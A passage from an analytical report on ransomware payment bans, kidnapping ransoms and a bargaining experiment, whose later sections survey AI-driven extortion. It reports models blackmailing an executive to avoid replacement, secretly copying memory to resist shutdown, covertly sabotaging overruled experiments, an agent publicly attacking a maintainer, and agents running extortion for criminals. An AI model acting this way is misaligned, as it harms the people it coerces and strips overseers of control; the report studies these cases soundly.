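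There is still a good argument for a narrow exception. Governments have abandoned firm public promises when the hostages mattered enough, and gangs would have reason to expect the same if a hospital's patients were dying. An exception in the law at least keeps the decision away from the victim's managers, who are under the most pressure to pay. It should require evidence that the victim cannot recover in time by other means and that a decryption key is likely to help. Few well-documented cases would have met that test.

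### Penalties

North Carolina's ban carries no penalty in the statute itself. Officials still have reasons to obey it, since a city has to account for its spending and can't easily hide a large payment from auditors. A private company could more easily hide such a payment, so a ban on private payments would depend much more on punishment.

A fine works like Bob's bond, so a £1 million fine would not stop a hospital that saves £10 million by paying. A fine large enough to change its decision would also take money from patient care.

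Penalties for the person who authorises the payment can be far smaller, because that person does not bear the hospital's losses. ITPro reports that the British government considered criminal penalties, fines and bans on sitting on company boards. In the Home Office's survey, 44 per cent of respondents thought civil penalties appropriate and 31 per cent favoured criminal ones. Some feared that punishment would lead victims to hide incidents. Personal penalties carry the greatest risk of this, since an executive who faces prosecution has a strong reason to hide a payment. Requiring two people to approve any payment, and protecting staff who report one, would make payments harder to hide.

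### Reporting

Australia requires some organizations to report ransom payments instead of requiring them to refuse to pay. Since May 2025, businesses with an annual turnover above A$3 million and certain operators of critical infrastructure have had to report a payment within 72 hours of making it. Hunton reported that New York considered banning payments by public agencies and private companies. In 2025 the state adopted a reporting law for local governments and public authorities instead. They must report an attack within 72 hours and a payment within 24 hours, and later explain why they paid.

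According to Westminster Brief, a British MP who wanted a similar law told Parliament that Australia's payment-reporting law had been successful so far. It is hard to know what success would mean. Reports of payments can show how much money gangs receive, but not what share of victims pay, because victims who refuse don't have to report. Britain's plan would collect reports of both attacks and payments from medium and large organisations, which could produce the best estimate yet of any country's payment rate. The government has admitted that it has no authoritative estimate now.

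Researchers will have no baseline if reporting and the ban start on the same day. If reporting starts a year or two earlier, they can compare attacks on the organisations the ban covers before and after it begins, using private companies as a comparison group. Reports also have to show which organisations are covered, even if the government keeps the names secret.

Reporting deadlines affect what officials can do. Gangs typically give victims 72 hours to pay, so a victim that waits until the last moment to report an attack may already have made its decision. A report within 24 hours of a payment could still help police trace the money, as it did in the Colonial case, but it comes too late for officials to stop the payment or give the victim better advice. The abandoned British scheme could have let them do both. Respondents worried about how long officials would take to decide, and an answer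 that took a week would come too late for a victim with three days to pay.

### Help for those who must refuse

A payment ban does not by itself restore files. North Carolina requires victims to consult its Department of Information Technology, and a state task force usually travels to the site of an attack. Government Technology reports that the task force includes the department, the National Guard, emergency managers and an association of local government technology staff. Even with this help, recovery can take weeks. In the British consultation, 79 per cent of respondents thought tailored support after an attack would help organisations comply with a ban, a larger share than chose extra guidance.

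The British plan is weakest on helping victims recover. The Cabinet Office says £90 million will support the ban, but the money is for small and medium-sized businesses, most of which will still be allowed to pay ransoms. The announcement includes no dedicated recovery fund for hospitals and councils, which will be barred from paying. WiredGov's *To Fight Ransomware, Turn to Incident Response Professionals* (2026) argues that Britain needs a body of accredited responders who can work with government agencies and move as quickly as the criminals. A ban makes that need more urgent, especially if a gang attacks several councils at once.

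Supporters of North Carolina's law expect it to push public bodies to prepare better, according to Lewis Brisbois' *North Carolina Prohibits Ransom Payments by State and Local Government Agencies*. Opponents reply that attackers often get past good security, sometimes through software flaws. Both can be right, since a ban gives a council a stronger reason to test its backups, but the council may not have the money or staff to do so.

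### How the rules meet the four conditions

Of the four conditions for deterrence by refusal, legislators can do little about how attackers choose targets. The rules differ on the other three:

| Rule | Will attackers know? | Will they believe it? | Can victims bear the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | Easily, from the victim's name | Probably, though the statute has no penalty | A state task force helps |
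| Florida | Only if they know which public bodies it covers | Probably, for the bodies it covers | State grants help local governments prepare |
| Pennsylvania's bill | Easily | Least in the worst attacks | The governor could allow payment |
| Counter Ransomware Initiative pledge | Yes, for national governments | Less than a law | Members offer each other help |
| US sanctions law | Only gangs under sanctions need to | Not if they can hide who they are | It adds no help |
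| Australia's reporting duty | It requires no refusal | It requires no refusal | Officials learn of payments only afterwards |
| British plan | Yes for hospitals, no for unlisted companies | Depends on fines and exemptions | Most of the new money goes elsewhere |

Britain will have particular trouble letting attackers know which companies its ban covers. The government plans to tell infrastructure companies privately that they are covered and, for security reasons, will not publish a list. Martin asked how a ban could deter attackers who cannot tell whether a victim may pay, and a government spokesperson did not respond. The secrecy is understandable, because a public list could help hostile states choose targets, but it also removes most of the ban's power to deter attacks on those companies.

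A company could tell the gang during negotiations that it isn't allowed to pay, but companies not covered by the rule could claim the same. It would be more convincing if a covered company could show its attackers an official letter confirming that the rule applies to it. The letter would come too late to prevent the break-in, but it could end the negotiation and perhaps discourage a second attack.

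Hospitals and councils don't have this problem, because a gang can identify them at once. For them, the ban mainly publicises an existing habit of refusing to pay. The London Weekly reports that British public bodies rarely pay, and quotes the security researcher Alan Woodward saying that the ban "puts hackers on notice". If these bodies already almost never pay, the ban can only change the minds of gangs that think they pay more often. American bans could change victims' behaviour more, since state and local governments in Sophos's survey paid much more often than other victims.

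### What happened after the state bans

Apparently no study isolates how North Carolina's or Florida's ban affected attacks or payments. The public record has only anecdotes. Hunton mentions an April 2022 ransomware attack on North Carolina A&T, a state university that the state's ban had covered for several months. That attack shows only that the ban did not protect every institution it covered.

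Measuring whether a ban on ransom payments reduces attacks would be difficult. If public bodies in a state reported 20 attacks in the year before a ban and 15 in the year after, the drop could easily be due to chance. Researchers would have to combine several years of data and compare the state with similar ones, while global attack rates and cities' willingness to report were also changing. Payments are even harder to study, because anyone who breaks the ban has a reason to hide it.

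North Carolina officials claim another benefit, one that doesn't depend on deterrence. Rob Main, the state's chief risk officer, told The Record that the law takes the decision about paying "off the table". Staff who know they cannot pay can start rebuilding immediately instead of waiting for executives, lawyers and negotiators to decide. But if the backups turn out to be useless, they don't have the option of paying.

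### An experiment with a penalty for paying

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can change one rule at a time. For *Coping with Digital Extortion*, Chen, Wang and Lang recruited people online to play a game in groups of one attacker and two defenders. Each group played 30 rounds for small amounts of real money.

In every round, each defender had data worth 100 points and could spend 30 points on security, which cut the chance of a successful attack from 80 to 30 per cent. The attacker saw who had invested, then either attacked one defender and named a ransom or took a guaranteed 40 points. If the attack succeeded, the defender could pay the ransom or lose the data.

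If everybody had played perfectly, both defenders would have invested and the attacker would never have attacked. But in the basic game, defenders actually invested about half the time, attackers attacked in about half the rounds, and about half the victims paid. The average ransom was 66 points.

Chen and colleagues then tried several changes, including a penalty of 15 points for paying and a message telling victims that they should not pay:

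| | Basic game | 15-point penalty | "Should not pay" message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ransom | 66.1 | 54.3 | 53.4 |
| Victims who paid | 49.6% | 63.3% | 31.9% |
| Rounds with an attack | 50.2% | 38.0% | 39.4% |

The clearest effect of the penalty was on the ransom, which fell by about 12 points (p = 0.004). Attackers thus absorbed most of the penalty, as Dey and Lahiri predicted they would respond to a tax when they can adjust their demands. A victim who paid now lost about 69 points in all, compared with 66 before, so it isn't surprising that the penalty didn't reduce payments. The payment rate rose and attacks fell, but neither change was statistically significant.

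A penalty would have to be much larger to end the trade. A victim should pay as long as the ransom and the penalty together cost less than the 100 points at stake. With a 15-point penalty, an attacker can therefore demand up to 85 points and expect 68 (80 per cent of 85) from attacking an unprotected victim, which is still better than the safe 40. Against a victim who calculates this way, attacking is worse than the safe option only if the penalty exceeds 50 points, half the value of the data. Small fines for ransom payments are therefore likely to lower ransoms but have little other effect.

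The message did better, cutting the payment rate by more than a third (p = 0.034), perhaps because players felt that paying was wrong. Telling players that 62 per cent of earlier victims had refused to pay had no significant effect. Telling institutions that refusal is expected may therefore work better than telling them it is common, although people playing for a few dollars are very different from a hospital board with patients to protect.

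Attackers in the basic game kept attacking even though they would have earned more by doing nothing. At the average ransom and payment rate, attacking an unprotected defender earned roughly 26 points, compared with 40 for not attacking. The "should not pay" message cut the expected return to about 14 points, yet the drop in attacks was not statistically significant. Some players may have been bored or hoped for a lucky round. Real gangs have stronger reasons to track their income, but they too may take a long time to notice that a group of victims has stopped paying.

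### The longer record of kidnapping

Italy adopted a stronger measure than a fine in a 1991 law. When criminals kidnapped someone for ransom, the authorities had to freeze the property of the victim and close relatives, which prosecutors had previously done only in some cases. This is Schelling's example of impounded assets as national policy, because it restricts the ability to pay instead of punishing payment afterwards. The law did allow controlled payments as part of police operations.

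The freeze can't explain most of the decline in kidnapping for ransom in Italy, although supporters of bans often credit it. Kidnappings peaked in the late 1970s, at about 75 in one year, and had already fallen a long way before 1991. Police had become better at finding kidnappers, and organised criminals had found easier ways to make money. The freeze may have helped to end the kidnappings that remained, which had almost disappeared by the end of the 1990s. But families also had a new reason not to call the police, so some kidnappings may have gone unrecorded.

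It did not remove the pressure on families either. In 1997 kidnappers seized the businessman Giuseppe Soffiantini and cut off part of his ear. They released him the following year after receiving a ransom of about five billion lire.

The closest equivalent to an asset freeze for ransomware would be a duty on banks and cryptocurrency exchanges to block payments. The Home Office was discussing the liability of financial firms in 2025. The abandoned requirement for advance notice would have given officials a similar chance to intervene, at least when the recipient was under sanctions. A multinational company could still pay through a foreign subsidiary, much as rich Italian families could borrow from friends abroad.

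Studies disagree about whether the US policy of making no concessions to terrorist kidnappers deters kidnapping. Brandt, George and Sandler estimated that successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), a study by Mellon, Bergen and Sterman for the think tank New America, found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens became hostages. It also found that 81 per cent of European hostages held by jihadist groups went free, compared with 25 per cent of Americans. Part of that difference may be because some captors wanted to kill Americans for publicity.

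Both results can hold if ransoms finance kidnapping in general but kidnappers do not choose victims by nationality. In that case, a country that refuses alone suffers all the harm of refusing, while its citizens get only a small share of the benefit. A country with a national ban on ransomware payments is in much the same position when gangs break into whatever systems they can reach.

### The case for bans and the case against

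The strongest economic case for a ban is the payment externality, the harm to others that a victim deciding alone has no reason to count. A ban also protects managers from a decision they are badly placed to make, as Main argued. Of those who answered the British consultation's survey, 72 per cent favoured the ban, and 60 per cent thought it would deter attacks on the organisations it covers. But respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent wider opinion, and their expectations are not evidence that the ban will work.

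Critics mainly doubt that a ban would deter attacks. Jamie MacColl of RUSI, a British defence think tank, thinks criminals are unlikely to study British law or the country's list of critical infrastructure. He warns that a ban could make recovery harder without making attacks less likely. At a RUSI workshop that Zorz describes, some participants pointed out that Britain probably has only a single-digit percentage of the world's ransomware victims. If it has 5 per cent, the ban covers a fifth of those, and a quarter of all victims currently pay, even perfect compliance would lower the worldwide payment rate only from 25 to 24.75 per cent, too small a change for any gang to notice.

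Still, opportunistic gangs often do most of their work after they break in, when they map the network, find the backups, steal files and negotiate. A gang that discovers it has broken into a British school might decide to spend that time on another target, if it knows about the ban and expects the school to obey it. The ban could therefore reduce serious attacks even if break-ins continued at the same rate. This is still a hypothesis, and the British reporting system would be a good way to test it.

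If gangs do respond, some may move to victims who can still pay, such as private companies just outside the British ban. A complete ban, which a quarter of respondents wanted, would close that gap within Britain, but it would also force small firms to refuse payment, and some might not survive. A narrower ban may still be worthwhile even if the total number of attacks stays the same, because moving an attack from a hospital to a retailer may save lives. Retailers could reasonably object to this, which is a reason to help companies outside the ban as well.

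Hidden payments are a more serious objection to a ban for private companies than for public bodies. TechRadar's *Ransomware and the UK's proposed ban on payments* warns that a ban could discourage disclosure and push payments offshore. A concealed payment still funds the gang, while police lose the information they need to trace it. The gang can also threaten the victim again, using proof that the victim broke the law by paying. Public bodies have less room to hide payments, but a supplier or insurer might pay on their behalf, so a ban should cover those payments too.

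Harm to patients is the objection to a payment ban that governments will find hardest to resist. A ban without exceptions would forbid a hospital to buy a decryption key even when it has lost its backups and other hospitals cannot take its patients. A working key might save lives in that case, although it would come too late to prevent many of the deaths that an attack causes. The argument that refusing to pay protects future patients depends on deterrence, which nobody has demonstrated.

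A government that bans hospitals from paying ransoms should therefore be able to restore essential services quickly without the attackers' help, and should test that it can before the ban begins. Otherwise the ban takes away a hospital's last option for a benefit that may never come.

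## What AI systems have done so far

Legislators have written no-payment rules with human gangs in mind, but in at least two cases a criminal has used an AI system to do most of the work of an extortion, including writing the ransom note. AI models have also made coercive demands to avoid being shut down, though the clearest examples come from simulations in which nobody was at risk.

### Extorting 17 organisations with Claude

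In the summer of 2025 a criminal used Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's AI model Claude write and run programs, to break into organisations and steal their data. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) estimates that the operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. This was data-theft extortion without encryption, so victims who paid could get only a promise that the criminal would keep their data private.

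Claude also used the stolen financial records to decide how much to demand from each victim, generally between $75,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin. Anthropic published a reconstruction of one ransom note, in which a six-figure demand appears as a fraction of what the victim could lose through cancelled contracts, fines and lawsuits. In the kidnapping model's terms, Claude was estimating W and asking for part of it.

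Human gangs do this too, but it takes time, so they often charge a mixed group of victims the same price. In the earlier example, suppose half the victims would lose $1 million and half would lose $200,000. A gang that sets one price makes the most by asking for $333,000, and collects an average of about $167,000 per victim. With separate prices it collects an average of $200,000, because the better-prepared victims now pay $67,000 each. Claude's estimates may have been poor, though. Budgets and bank balances show how much a victim can pay, which may be very different from how much it would lose if its files became public.

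The ransom notes set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours, with penalties that grew over time. Claude also drew up "profit plans" that listed other ways to make money from each theft, such as selling the data to other criminals or extorting the people named in it. One option in Anthropic's reconstruction was to threaten those people while the organisation was still deciding whether to pay, although the reconstructed ransom note included a promise to destroy the data after payment. Such plans make a criminal harder to deter, because the stolen data can still earn money if the victim refuses to pay.

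The criminal supplied the preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude then helped decide which data to take and how to word the demands. Anthropic thinks one person with this kind of help can do the work of a criminal team. If so, it becomes harder to deter attacks by refusing to pay, which works best when attacks are expensive. In the earlier example of an attack that cost $100,000, a gang broke even only if 59 per cent of the victims whose data it encrypted paid. If AI cut the cost to $10,000, about 6 per cent would be enough.

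Anthropic banned the accounts involved. It did not report whether any victim paid, so the case is good evidence of how an AI system can set a ransom but no evidence of how effective the amounts it chose were.

### JadePuffer and the missing key

In late June 2026 an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, attacked an organisation's database server. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) called this the first documented extortion operation that a language model had driven "end-to-end". Clark directs threat research at Sysdig, the security company that discovered the attack and named its operator JadePuffer.

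There is strong evidence that a model did the work. The attack code was full of explanatory comments, which people rarely write in throwaway scripts but language models add by default. When a login failed, the agent found the problem and issued a working fix 31 seconds later.

But "end-to-end" overstates the agent's role. In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark adds that a person set up the operation, provided the servers behind it and chose the victim. The agent also logged in to the database with an administrator's password that it does not seem to have found during the attack, which suggests that a person had obtained it earlier. The two accounts are compatible if "end-to-end" means from the break-in to the ransom note. JadePuffer was therefore extortion that an AI carried out for a person, not extortion that the AI initiated.

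According to Clark, the victim could not have recovered the encrypted data by paying. The agent generated a random key, displayed it once and never saved or sent it. The agent corrected its mistakes, so it presumably read the output of its commands, and a copy of the key might conceivably have survived in its logs. But the attack included no way to return the key. The agent also deleted whole databases. According to a comment in its code, another server held copies, but Sysdig found no evidence of any.

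A ransom payment might not have reached the criminal. The bitcoin address in the note is a standard example in developers' documentation, but it also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoins. Clark could not tell whether the operator controlled that wallet or the model had reproduced the address from its training data, in which case the payment would have gone to a stranger.

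Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, reports that Aaron Walton of the security company Expel saw the missing key as a sign of an unskilled operator. Experienced gangs usually supply a working key, but a beginner who leaves the work to an AI agent may not know that there is no key to supply. The chance that the files stay lost after payment (b in the kidnapping model) was close to 1 here, so a victim who knew this would have paid nothing.

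The same operator soon fixed the problem. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes a second operation in July that used a program built to encrypt trained AI models and their training data. The program protects its encryption key so that only someone with a matching private key can recover it, so the operator could probably have restored the files after payment.

The new note did not state a price. It told victims to make contact within seven days or lose the key permanently, and offered payment instructions and a key within 48 hours. It also warned that each victim had a different key, so a key bought by one victim would not work for another.

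Sysdig estimates that rebuilding a model costs between $75,000 and $500,000. If a is 0.5, the kidnapping model would put the attacker's best demand between $25,000 and $167,000. A recent backup would reduce W to the cost of repeating the work done since. Sysdig found no sign that the attacker had stolen data to use as a second threat. Victims also had reason to distrust the offer of a key, because both notes gave the same email address and anyone could link it to the earlier attack, in which payment would have bought nothing. Clark does not report whether anyone paid in either case.

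### A simulated executive and his affair

Both of these criminals presumably wanted money. *Agentic Misalignment*, a study Anthropic published in June 2025, tested whether a model would coerce someone for ends of its own. The model played "Alex", an agent that read a fictional company's email and could send messages without anyone's approval. Anthropic instructed it to serve American interests. It learned from the emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was about to replace it with a model that had a more global outlook, and that he was having an affair.

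Many models blackmailed the executive without being told to. In an early version of the test, Claude Opus 4 made a complete coercive demand, with both a threat and an assurance. It threatened to send details of the executive's affair to his wife and the board, and added, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

Anthropic then ran the test 100 times on each of 16 models from several companies. It also ran a version without the conflict of goals, in which the model had no assigned goal and its replacement had the same priorities but performed better. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model resorted to blackmail:

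| Model | Replacement and conflict of goals | Replacement alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87 | 63 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86 | 45 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51 | 38 |
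| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 |

The average blackmail rate across the 16 models fell from 62 to 33 per cent when Anthropic removed the conflict of goals and left only the threat of replacement. Opus 4's rate changed little, but GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing altogether. The version with only the threat of replacement is better evidence about an AI's own demands, because in the other version a model that avoided replacement was also pursuing a goal its operators had given it.

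It is unclear why models resisted a replacement that shared their priorities. In their written reasoning, some assumed that losing them would hurt the company, some distrusted what Johnson had written about the new system, and some simply asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspects a combination of reasons.

Anthropic tested the effect of a conflict of goals alone mainly by giving the models a chance to leak confidential blueprints to a rival company that shared their goal. It assured them that they would not be replaced. All 16 leaked the blueprints, at rates from 4 to 100 per cent. A conflict of goals can therefore lead a model to harm its operator even when the model isn't threatened, though these results don't show how often it would lead to blackmail. When Anthropic removed both the conflict and the threat of replacement, no model blackmailed anyone.

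Some models harmed Johnson without demanding anything. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 told his wife about the affair in a message disguised as an automatic company alert. Gemini 2.5 Flash once announced the affair to the entire staff. A policy on coercive demands would not have helped Johnson in these cases, because he had no chance to give in or refuse.

When Anthropic instructed Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate in the version of the test with both pressures fell from 96 per cent but was still 37 per cent.

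### Whether the tests mean anything

The setting was contrived. Anthropic repeatedly revised the prompts to make two of its own models, Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4, more likely to misbehave. The percentages therefore don't show how often a model would blackmail someone at a real company, and Anthropic knew of no such case when it published the study. But Google's two Gemini models resorted to blackmail about as often as Opus 4, and the revisions do not explain this because Anthropic had not tuned the prompts for those models.

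The scenario also gave the models few ethical ways to prevent their replacement. Colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, the chief executive was out of reach, and anyone likely to succeed Johnson agreed with him. Anthropic acknowledges that models preferred ethical methods when available, so an agent that could appeal to somebody would probably blackmail less often. Still, the models could have accepted their replacement. In one demonstration, Claude listed doing nothing as an option and then chose to threaten Johnson.

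Another possible explanation is that the models recognised the test and did what it seemed to call for. Anthropic examined this by asking Opus 4, in 500 runs, to consider first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. The model used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was in a test. If these statements reflect the model's actual assessment, the tests may understate the risk.

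That comparison is weaker than it looks because Anthropic did not control which conclusion the model reached, and something else about a run might have made the model more likely both to treat the situation as real and to blackmail. A model's written reasoning may also not reflect how it reached its decision. Asking whether the situation was real seems to have greatly reduced blackmail. The overall rate was at most 30 per cent, even if every run in which the model reached no conclusion ended in blackmail, compared with at least 86 per cent when nobody raised the question.

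*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that intervened inside a model instead of relying on what it wrote. Suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test raised its blackmail rate from zero to about 7 per cent. Recognising the test therefore probably accounted for some of its good behaviour, though the model still did not blackmail anyone in most runs.

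The role-play objection is that the models were only acting out a familiar story about a rogue AI. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) largely agree about the cause in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of conversations with users and included almost nothing like the blackmail test, in which a model acts through tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude therefore treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters typically do in such stories. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

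The Next Web (2026) points out that a threat does the same harm even if the model is only playing a part. A model that can send real emails can cause harm while it acts out a story.

### What later training changed

If the behaviour came from a story, different training might change it. Kutasov and colleagues tested this on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22 per cent of runs across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of a model refusing similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also included good ethical reasons for refusing the temptations, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1 per cent.

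A very different set of examples worked just as well with one twenty-eighth as much text. A user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, so the model itself never had anything to gain by misbehaving. Their success is better evidence of a general change than success from training on scenarios close to the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader check of its conduct.

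In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. This training cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and they expect more text of this kind to lower it further. They also found that the benefits of such training persisted through later training stages.

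The Next Web reported in May 2026 that every Claude model starting with Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero on Anthropic's tests. These scores are not equally good evidence of how the models behave elsewhere, because Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 directly on scenarios similar to the tests. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which also scored zero but had no such training.

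A model that scores zero in 100 runs, the number used in the original study, could still have a true blackmail rate as high as 3 per cent. Descriptions of the blackmail scenario may also have appeared in newer models' training data, which could help those models recognise it. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the study.

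### Sabotage and persuasion in newer models

Lynch and colleagues tested models from six companies for misconduct in new scenarios, running most tests 20 times per model. Because they deliberately searched for failures, their figures show that models are capable of misconduct but don't measure how often it occurs in deployed models.

None of their four main examples is a coercive demand. In one scenario, managers at an AI laboratory overruled an agent's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of those it hid what it had done. Ten other models never interfered covertly, though all sometimes stopped or changed the work without permission and told the team. An institution facing hidden sabotage has no demand to refuse and may not know that it is in a dispute.

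In another scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 found that its company was preparing to publish a misleading safety claim. Managers told it to drop the matter, and the company went ahead. The model then gave evidence to a hesitant employee, mentioned that the files might soon disappear and helped her word a post for researchers outside the company. The model pressured her but did not coerce her, since it warned her of the risk to her job and never threatened to harm her if she did nothing.

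In one of the additional simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member over a vote. This is a case of AI-run extortion, similar to what Claude did for the criminal in 2025 but on a smaller scale.

Lynch and colleagues also wrote a scenario in which an operator told an agent to shut down. They based the scenario on an agent involved in a real dispute. Gemini had instructions to comply, but first copied its memory files to a public website. When the operator told it to remove them, it made a secret copy.

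### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code. The agent then published an 1,100-word blog post about him. The post accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and of deciding that AI agents were unwelcome, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

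Lynch and colleagues describe the post as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into changing his mind. The post fits the definition of a coercive demand only loosely, because the agent published the attack instead of threatening to. The agent also does not seem to have offered to take the post down if he accepted the code, so giving in could have protected him only from further attacks.

Nobody has established for certain who or what directed the agent. It ran on OpenClaw, software that gives AI models broad freedom to act on a user's behalf. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – Forensics and More Fallout*, Shambaugh (2026) shows that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software ran the account, but a person could still have sent it an instruction.

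The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In a statement that Shambaugh published in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward* (2026), the operator called the project a social experiment and denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance. The operator had supervised the agent very little and, when it asked about comments on its code, often told it to respond without asking. After people complained about the attack, the operator told the agent to "act more professional" but left it running for days.

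The operator also released a file of instructions that defined the agent's personality. The instructions described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it not to be an "asshole" and not to stand down when it was right. None of them called for attacks on people. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person posed as an agent. He was the target of the attack, and his estimates depend partly on a statement by an anonymous person with an obvious reason to deny responsibility. 404 Media is more sceptical of claims about independent agents, and notes that people were behind much of the activity on Moltbook, a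 social network supposedly for AI agents.

Even if Shambaugh's favoured explanation is right and the agent chose the attack itself, this is not a clear case of an AI making its own demand. The agent was working on a task its operator had given it, which was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes.

Shambaugh published his own account within hours and thinks it limited the damage. The agent later posted an apology but did not remove the attack. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its account on the code-sharing site GitHub then became inactive.

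## How an AI's own demands would differ

Anthropic's blackmail tests measured whether an AI model would threaten someone, but did not follow the bargaining that would come next in a real case. To judge how that bargaining might go, we can ask how each feature that decides a ransomware case would change if an AI made the demands. Some of the answers have much better evidence than others. We call an answer "observed" if somebody has recorded it in a real case or a test, "inferred" if it follows from a model or from observations under some assumptions, and "conjectured" if it is an untested guess.

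### What an AI could ask for

Money is easy to bargain over. A ransomware gang can ask for $500,000 and settle for half, and police sometimes recover part of the payment, as they did for Colonial. In Anthropic's test, Claude demanded that an executive cancel a plan to wipe it. An AI might also demand computing power, access to more systems or the public release of a copy of itself. Researchers have observed demands to keep running, at least in simulations, but the others are conjecture.

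An operator could meet some of these demands in part, by postponing a wipe for a week or lending a tenth of the computing power, but it could not partly release an AI model. In the kidnapping model, the freedom to make a lower offer held the ransom down to $333,000 for a victim with $1 million at stake. Without that freedom, and if harm is certain to follow a refusal, the victim does better to accept any concession that costs less than the full $1 million. If the concession would cost $2 million, a gang could lower its price, but an AI that wants only to be released has nothing smaller to ask for. One can infer that indivisible demands should lead to both larger concessions and more failed negotiations.

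Concessions also differ in whether the victim can take them back. An operator who lends computing power can withdraw it the next day if they still control the machines. They can't recall a released model, because anyone may have copied it.

An institution might therefore prefer a concession it can reverse, but this makes the AI's assurance that it will leave the victim alone less credible. If the executive in the test had cancelled the wipe, he could have scheduled another for the following day, so the AI would have needed to keep the evidence of his affair for as long as it wanted to run. A gang can leave its victim alone once it has been paid, but an AI that has won only permission to continue has to maintain its threat, because the permission may end when the threat does. This is also an inference, but it assumes only that the AI's survival still depends on the person it threatened.

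A concession can also strengthen the next demand. Extra access gives an AI more to damage, which raises W. With a at 0.5, each extra dollar of W adds 33 cents to the best demand. If an institution ends a dispute by granting access that raises W from $1 million to $2.5 million, the most it would concede next time rises from $333,000 to $833,000. A ransom strengthens a gang too, but most of the harm from later attacks falls on other victims. An institution that concedes to its own AI system is likely to be the next victim, so it has a selfish reason to refuse that most ransomware victims lack.

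### Cheaper attacks and smaller victims

The smallest victim worth attacking depends on the cost of an attack. When an attack cost $100,000, that victim had a W of $300,000. If the cost falls to $1,000, the threshold falls to $3,000, which would include small shops and many households.

The best evidence on cost comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's models attacked a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, cost $429 and took 42.6 hours.

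At $168 an attack, the smallest victim worth attacking would have a W of about $500. The threshold for real attacks would be higher, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The $168 also leaves out the cost of collecting and laundering a ransom. If only one attempt in twenty succeeded against a defended network, each success would cost $3,360 and the threshold would be about $10,000. Success was observed in the test, but the cost of nearly $1,000 for a real attack is an inference.

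Some targets may still be out of reach, however much is spent on attacking them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests against real software and hardware, the model solved 39 per cent of challenges rated Hard and none rated Elite.

Criminals can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's cost estimates for a simulated attack that used 100 million tokens, the units of text that models process. The attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open. These prices are per attempt, successful or not. On one simulated network, open models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones.

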